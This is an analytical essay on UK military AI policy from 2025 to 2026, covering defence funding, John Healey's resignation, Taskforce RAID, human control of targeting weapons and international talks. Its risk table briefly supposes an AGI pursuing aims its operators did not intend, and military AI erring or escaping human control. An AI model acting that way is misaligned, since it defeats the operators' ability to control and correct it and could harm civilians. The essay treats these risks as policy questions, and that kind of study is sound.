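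The £4 billion covers this Parliament, while the £5 billion runs to March 2030, after the latest possible date for an election, so the higher figure is not necessarily an increase. The plan's section on autonomy gives no earlier level of spending, so readers cannot use it to confirm a doubling. In the table on novel technology, annual spending on "AI and autonomy" and "uncrewed systems" together doubles from £710 million in 2026/27 to about £1.46 billion in 2029/30, but this total includes AI and the period starts two years after Labour took office.

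The individual projects with a price in the autonomy section add up to about £4.8 billion, and three others have no price, so the total is plausible. Nearly half of this money goes to two naval programmes: a fleet of uncrewed vessels with the ships that will control them, and the next phase of an existing mine-hunting programme with France. RUSI had warned that vague targets would allow the MOD to rebrand existing work as transformation. Autonomous vessels are well suited to mine-hunting because they keep sailors out of minefields, but the MOD was already pursuing this before the SDR.

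Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that the plan contains more than £5 billion for military AI. But the plan's AI chapter gives costs for only four projects, which total £300 million, and the combined line for AI and autonomy is about £3.6 billion. Drone Wars UK may have included AI spending within larger programmes, which account for much of it according to the plan. The published figures are not enough to calculate a precise total.

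These promises also depend on how the MOD buys equipment. The Reviewers wanted it to sign contracts within three months for commercial technology, one year for upgrades and two years for major platforms. The Defence Industrial Strategy of September 2025 took up procurement reform, along with plans to increase exports and support smaller firms. The MOD introduced the three-speed system in April 2026. Officials have used at least one of its new commercial routes for more than 300 purchases, but this does not yet show that contracts arrive faster.

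### The delayed plan and Healey's resignation

The Defence Investment Plan was supposed to turn the Reviewers' ideas into a list of purchases the MOD could afford. Healey had promised to complete it in autumn 2025 but missed that deadline. Work across government finished in January 2026, according to Healey, but he and the Treasury could not agree on the money. PBS's *UK defense secretary abruptly resigns, saying government won't spend enough on military* (2026) mentions reports of the dispute. Companies had to wait to learn what the forces would buy, and Jarvis later acknowledged to industry that recent months had not been easy.

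Healey received the full financial settlement on 8 June 2026 and resigned three days later. He told Starmer in his resignation letter that the settlement "falls well short of what is required" (LabourList, *John Healey resigns as Defence Secretary*, 2026). He also objected that most of the extra money would come in later years, while the pressure on the forces was greatest in the first two. Defence spending would reach 2.6% of GDP in 2027 under existing plans, and only 2.68% in 2030. Healey wanted a commitment to 3% in 2030. He did not single out AI, but wrote that without this commitment he would have to make decisions that reduced the forces' readiness and increased the risk to people on operations.

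Starmer (2026), in *2026 Letter to John Healey Following his Resignation*, replied that the plan would deliver an unprecedented increase sustainably. He said money would come from other departments, and that "irresponsible borrowing" would weaken the public finances on which security also depends. The two men agreed about the threat and the need to spend more, but disagreed about how quickly the government could do it.

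Barrons (2026), one of the Reviewers, took Healey's side the same day in *John Healey’s resignation highlights profound strategic failure in the UK government’s approach*. He wrote that the government had decided "not to fully fund its own review" and was going backwards. He argued that the proposed funding would not pay for the transformation. He called this a political choice, given public spending of about £1.3 trillion a year, and urged ministers to seek private investment as well. The Reviewers had planned for ten years, but Barrons now thought the country needed to be in a much better position within three to five.

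His case for moving money between departments is stronger than his case for private finance. Investors expect a return, so their money would mostly let the government buy equipment sooner and pay for it later. That could still be worthwhile if the danger is greatest in the next few years.

Jarvis published the plan on 30 June, at least seven months late. It provides £298 billion over four years, £15 billion more than the previous settlement. He told MPs that this included £1.5 billion added since he took the job, and that he had shifted another £1 billion within the plan to reflect how wars are now fought. Most of the £15 billion was for day-to-day costs such as training and keeping ships and aircraft available, which partly answered Healey's concern about readiness. But the £1.5 billion was only about 0.5% of the four-year total. The plan puts spending at 2.7% of GDP at the end of the decade,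 close to the figure Healey had rejected, and promises 3% in the next Parliament without naming a year.

The plan also partly addresses RUSI's criticism that most of the SDR's firm targets were for new organisations and processes, and few were for what the forces should be able to do. It sets dates for several autonomous systems and requires the MOD to report progress to Parliament every year, starting by July 2027. It still has no measure of the Army's lethality.

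### What the plan provides for AI

The Defence AI Investment Fund has become part of Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), which the government announced in June 2026. The plan's summary calls the taskforce the "AI investment fund". The taskforce has a protected budget of £100 million over four years and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff.

RAID will work in bursts of six to nine months on four problems: planning military operations, coordinating swarms of uncrewed systems, analysing intelligence, and understanding radio and radar signals when the enemy is disrupting them. The Reviewers had proposed a broader fund to spread AI across the whole of defence. Focusing on four problems may produce results sooner, but it leaves less room for routine uses such as maintenance or personnel records, where mistakes are usually easier to correct, although the plan says the MOD will pursue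 AI in its offices separately.

Another £100 million goes to Project FRONTIER, which supplies software to support decisions, and to related work. The plan says this will prepare the MOD for "Transformational AI", a term it does not define. It also identifies computing power as a critical limit on what the forces can do. The other two priced projects are £80 million for software to help Army commanders and £20 million to analyse underwater surveillance data. Jarvis separately announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI.

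The plan clarifies the position of the Defence AI Centre, which Labour inherited. Ministers intend to develop it as the MOD's "enduring centre for AI delivery" and to recruit more specialists.

Healey's complaint about timing also applies to this part of the budget. Funding for AI and autonomy starts at £380 million in 2026/27 and rises to £1.3 billion in 2029/30, so only about 30% comes in the first two years. A gradual rise is partly justified because the MOD lacks digital staff and could waste money by spending it too quickly. But AI systems change greatly in four years, and the Reviewers called the shift towards AI and autonomy an immediate priority.

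On 2 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two contracts under a newer £180 million scheme that makes the government an early customer for British AI companies. Arondite, a defence firm with about 80 staff, received £3.1 million to support Taskforce RAID. Its software will let the forces swap AI models without rebuilding the systems underneath, which should make them less dependent on any single supplier. Doubleword received £2 million to run openly available models on British computers and to try to halve the cost of using them. The scheme also covers civilian work, so not all of the £180 million is for defence.

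The same announcement reported nearly £1 billion in private commitments to defence and resilience that week, which suggests that Barrons was right about investors' interest. The government was still quoting £298 billion for the four years. Healey, by then Chancellor, said that every pound spent on defence "must work twice", by equipping the forces and helping British business. His department is now responsible for the next spending review, in which the government has promised to show how it will pay for 3%.

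## What the leaders have said about AI risk and human control

Labour's defence ministers and the Reviewers have warned most often that Britain will adopt AI more slowly than its enemies. The table separates four risks because reducing one can make another worse. For example, buying a targeting system quickly may help Britain keep pace with Russia, but it leaves less time to find the system's faults.

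| Risk | Example | Who has addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind rivals | An enemy finds and attacks targets faster than British forces can | Healey, in 2025 and 2026; the Reviewers |
| Hostile use of AI | A state uses AI to break into military networks | The Reviewers, on cyber attack; Jarvis, by funding defences against AI threats |
| British military AI that errs or escapes human control | Software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher | Healey and the defence chiefs, in a general promise of ethical use; the Reviewers, indirectly |
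| Danger from AGI itself | A system with general abilities pursues aims its operators did not intend | The Reviewers discuss AGI but do not describe this danger |

Robertson, Barrons and Hill signed their report together, so it does not show whether they weigh these risks differently.

### The Reviewers on AGI, regulation and ethics

*The Strategic Defence Review 2025* defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people's ability to understand, learn and apply knowledge across a range of situations unaided. It calls forecasts of AGI's arrival "uncertain but shortening, with profound implications for Defence", but does not explain those implications. Its definition covers only what such a system could do, not whether its operators could control it.

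The Reviewers mention AGI once more, in the chapter on the Integrated Force, as another reason to build the common digital foundation. They argue that better data and digital systems would help prepare for AGI's "profound potential impact". None of the 62 recommendations mentions AGI.

There is a case for this restraint, since nobody knows when AGI will arrive and a defence review cannot settle policy for the whole government. But the Reviewers were planning to 2035 and thought the forecast timelines were getting shorter, so they had reason to suggest some inexpensive preparation. Their first recommendation is that senior leaders across government rehearse the risks of nuclear escalation in wargames. They could have proposed a similar exercise on what Britain should do if a rival, or a company, announced that it had built AGI.

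The Reviewers are clearer about hostile use of AI. They expect AI, quantum technology and growing dependence on satellites to cause the most disruptive changes in cyber threats. They also warn that cheap commercial technology will give more states and armed groups access to advanced capabilities. Most of their remedies, such as retiring old computer systems and creating a single command for cyber and electromagnetic operations, would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

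In the chapter on threats, the Reviewers write that regulation is not keeping up with many of the most disruptive technologies, and that Britain's competitors are "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" in developing and using them. Both statements concern emerging technology in general, including AI. The prediction about competitors is plausible, but how Britain should respond is less obvious. One minister could use it to argue for fewer restrictions on British forces. Another could argue that Britain needs better defences against unrestricted weapons but should keep its own rules, because an unreliable weapon endangers the side that owns it. The Reviewers do not choose between these positions.

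The report does not discuss how the laws of war apply to AI, and it sets no standard for human control of conventional weapons. It does state explicitly that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which the Reviewers say ensures "that political control is maintained at all times".

The Reviewers' language on other weapons varies. In the introduction, they describe modern warfare as involving "military systems making decisions at machine-speed". In the passage on Project ASGARD, they promise "machine-speed decision support", which implies that a person still makes the decision. The difference matters for the digital targeting web, because they never say whether its "deciders" must be people.

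The Strategic Defence Review comes closest to setting a safety threshold when it says that AI and autonomy must reach "the necessary levels of capability and trust" before Britain relies less on crewed fighters. Making trust a condition is sensible, but the Review does not say who would judge it or what evidence would be enough.

Elsewhere the Strategic Defence Review calls for looser rules. Recommendation 39 asked the MOD to set out options by April 2026 for a regulatory "sandbox", an area of sea where the Navy and companies could test autonomous vessels under more flexible regulation. This could improve safety as well as speed, since a vessel that fails in a closed area is less likely to hit anyone. The Review similarly criticises a trend towards "safety at all costs" in training, and says the forces should take managed risks in exercises so that they do not have to take them in battle.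 The same reasoning would support hard tests of military AI before it reaches the front line, though the Review does not apply it there.

The Reviewers may have seen no need to repeat the MOD's existing policy on AI in weapons, so the gaps do not mean that they rejected existing safeguards. But they asked for a protected fund to speed up AI adoption without asking for a corresponding increase in testing or legal review. If adoption accelerates and the number of people checking the systems stays the same, each system will get less scrutiny.

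### Healey and the case for speed

Healey's main argument in 2025 was about speed. In his foreword to the SDR, he wrote that whoever gets new technology to their forces quickest "will win". In the Commons, he said more cautiously that the fastest side "will have the advantage". He based both claims on the war in Ukraine.

He developed the argument in a letter to defence staff on 10 June 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*. The Chief of the Defence Staff, the National Armaments Director, the ministry's top civil servant and the head of the nuclear programme also signed it. "We must adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries," they wrote, or Britain would lose its operational advantage. They said that the capabilities of AI models were doubling every four months, but did not name a measure. The figure probably refers to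 the length of the software tasks that models can complete. That shows how quickly the technology is improving, but it is a poor guide to how well a model would identify targets when an enemy is jamming its sensors or using decoys.

The case for speed is strong where delay does clear harm. An air-defence crew that cannot process radar signals as fast as the enemy launches drones will lose people and equipment. But fielding a system early helps only if it works, and British forces in peacetime, unlike Ukraine's, have no daily fighting to expose faults. Fast adoption therefore makes realistic testing more important for Britain.

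The letter does address the risk of error. Its signatories said that AI had to be "applied responsibly and ethically", and they listed several actions that could help:

- develop the MOD's legal and ethical framework for using AI
- work with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on ways to evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task"
- keep an up-to-date assessment of adversaries' AI and where it is heading
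- assess how AI changes the risks and opportunities in deterrence.

The commitment to work with the Institute is the most practical of these, but also one of the most tentative, because the signatories promised only to "explore the development" of such tests. Evaluating any model for any task is also very ambitious. A useful military test would have to include the operator, because a model can perform well alone and still contribute to a bad decision if its operator is tired, trusts it too much, or cannot tell when its output is unreliable.

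The letter gives no deadline for any of the actions. The legal and ethical framework appears near the end of a list about people and culture, after measures to give civil servants AI objectives and to include AI in all major exercises. The ministry aimed to make frontier models, the most capable available, accessible "as soon as possible across all classifications". The new taskforce's four priorities included swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems, but the signatories did not say what part a person would play in deciding whether a swarm attacks, and they did not mention AGI.

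Healey resigned the day after the letter appeared, which left Jarvis and then Streeting to carry out its promises. Jarvis's £115 million for defences against AI threats seems to concern hostile use of AI, and is not a position on human control of British weapons. When Pollard assured MPs in 2024 that AI was no replacement for human involvement, he was talking about the software that summarised evidence for the review, so he was not taking a position on control of weapons either.

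### Human involvement with seconds to decide

The policy on AI in weapons predates the Labour government. In June 2022 the Conservative government published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which set out ethical principles for military AI. It called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may provide this by supervising the weapon in real time, or by setting limits beforehand on how it operates, such as the area it can search or the kind of object it can attack.

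The ministry published JSP 936, which contains its rules on dependable AI, in November 2024, while Healey was Defence Secretary. This Joint Service Publication applies across defence. It turns the 2022 principles into duties for the people who develop and use AI, and requires senior officers to take responsibility for it in their parts of the organisation. The principles include human responsibility, reliability, and that people who work with a system understand it adequately. The June 2026 promise to develop a legal and ethical framework suggests that the ministry's leaders thought the 2022 policy and JSP 936 were not enough, or at least needed updating.

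Suppose that software watching a drone's video marks a vehicle as a missile launcher about to fire on British troops. The operator has eight seconds. There are at least three ways to arrange the decision:

| Arrangement | What happens in the eight seconds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The weapon attacks only if the operator agrees | The operator may have time to check little beyond whether the picture looks right |
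| Veto | The weapon attacks unless the operator stops it | Hesitation or a broken radio link leads to an attack |
| Limits set in advance | The weapon attacks any launcher it recognises inside an approved area | Nobody looks at this particular vehicle |

The 2022 wording could allow all three if the ministry judged them appropriate to the context. The ministry tells suppliers to the targeting web that humans must remain "in the loop", and only approval clearly meets that requirement. The two phrases therefore set different standards, although ministers and officials can use either to reassure the public.

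A flexible standard has advantages. A warship's gun may have to fire at an incoming missile before any sailor could study it. Over open sea, with few civilians nearby and a target that moves unlike anything else around it, limits set in advance may be adequate, and requiring approval could get the crew killed. The vehicle is a harder case. The laws of war require the attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and limits set an hour earlier cannot account for a bus that has just arrived behind the vehicle.

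The "context-appropriate" principle is thus reasonable but incomplete, because it sets no minimum time or amount of information for a decision. A commander under pressure could decide that the context justified very little human involvement, and an outsider would struggle to show that he was wrong.

The ministry could make the principle more precise by testing people and software together. In an exercise, it could insert false recommendations at realistic speed and count how many the operators rejected. If the operators approved nearly all of them, their approval would provide little control, even under carefully written rules. The ministry could then give operators more time, restrict the system to simpler targets or stop using it for attacks.

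### Britain's position in international talks

Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Many governments and campaigners want a new treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Before Labour took office, Britain argued that existing humanitarian law applied to these weapons and that countries should agree on good practice instead of negotiating a ban.

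The Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. In UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), a written answer of 20 October, Uma Kumaran replied for the Foreign Office that the Labour government promotes the "safe, legal and ethical" development and use of military AI. She said Britain had co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI in the military domain and contributed to the Secretary-General's report that followed. Britain also co-sponsors the Responsible AI in the Military Domain process, a series of international meetings, and works on the subject with NATO.

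Kumaran said the aim was a better understanding of opportunities and risks, and "practical risk-reduction measures". She did not mention a treaty or autonomous weapons, so it is unclear from her answer whether Labour has changed Britain's earlier position on them. Voluntary measures can attract countries that would refuse a treaty, and governments can revise them as the technology changes. They are less useful against the problem the Reviewers identified, because a competitor that ignores common ethical standards can also ignore a voluntary declaration. It could break a treaty too, but other states would then have an agreed rule to invoke against it.

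### The critics and the ministry's answers

Action on Armed Violence, a British charity that studies the harm weapons do to civilians, published two criticisms in autumn 2026. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) argued that the government was speeding up military AI while secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published in November, added concerns about civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm.

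The ministry has defended secrecy on security grounds, for example when it refused to name the software that helped with the review. Security is a good reason to hide how a targeting system works, since an enemy who knew its weaknesses could deceive it. It is a much weaker reason to hide which rank of officer can approve the system's use, or how many systems have failed their tests, because publishing either would not help an enemy very much.

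The ministry wants to avoid relying on any one contractor. Healey and the defence chiefs wanted a way of buying AI that would avoid "vendor lock-in" and make room for small British firms. Like the ministry's plan to own the data definitions in its targeting software, this should make suppliers easier to replace. It does less to help officials understand a model that a company built and trained, and the same letter included a promise to seek access to the most advanced American models. Independent testing by the AI Security Institute would help officials more with this, if the ministry gives the institute enough access and acts on the results.

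The dispute over whether the safeguards are weak is partly about evidence. The ministry has JSP 936, the 2022 policy and its promise of human checks, but outsiders lack evidence of how often these rules have stopped or changed a project. The annual progress reports that the MOD must give Parliament from July 2027 would be an obvious place for such figures.

Overton's point about civilian harm also applies to AI. The ministry's usual assurance is that a person will check the software's recommendations. But if the ministry does not record the harm its attacks cause, it cannot compare attacks that used AI with those that did not, and it will have trouble correcting a system that repeatedly makes the same mistake. If AI makes attacks more accurate, as supporters of these systems hope, better records would also help the ministry argue for using it.

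On the same day as Overton's second article, Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported a freedom of information response showing that the ministry does not track this use centrally and leaves individual staff to verify information that AI generates. This is a defensible position for ordinary drafting. An official who signs a paper should answer for its contents whatever tools he used, and a register of every AI-assisted paragraph would create a lot of work for little benefit.

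The arrangement is weaker when many people use the same tool. If a model invented a legal precedent or consistently misread one kind of intelligence report, each official might see only one odd result, and nobody would have a list of the other papers to check. The risk is likely to grow, because the June letter urged all staff to use AI and move away from "scepticism and occasional use". Its signatories presumably meant reluctance to try the tools, but staff will need some scepticism about the results if they are the main check on them. Recording AI use only in advice for ministers, legal assessments and work on targeting would let the ministry trace the most serious errors without monitoring everything its staff write.
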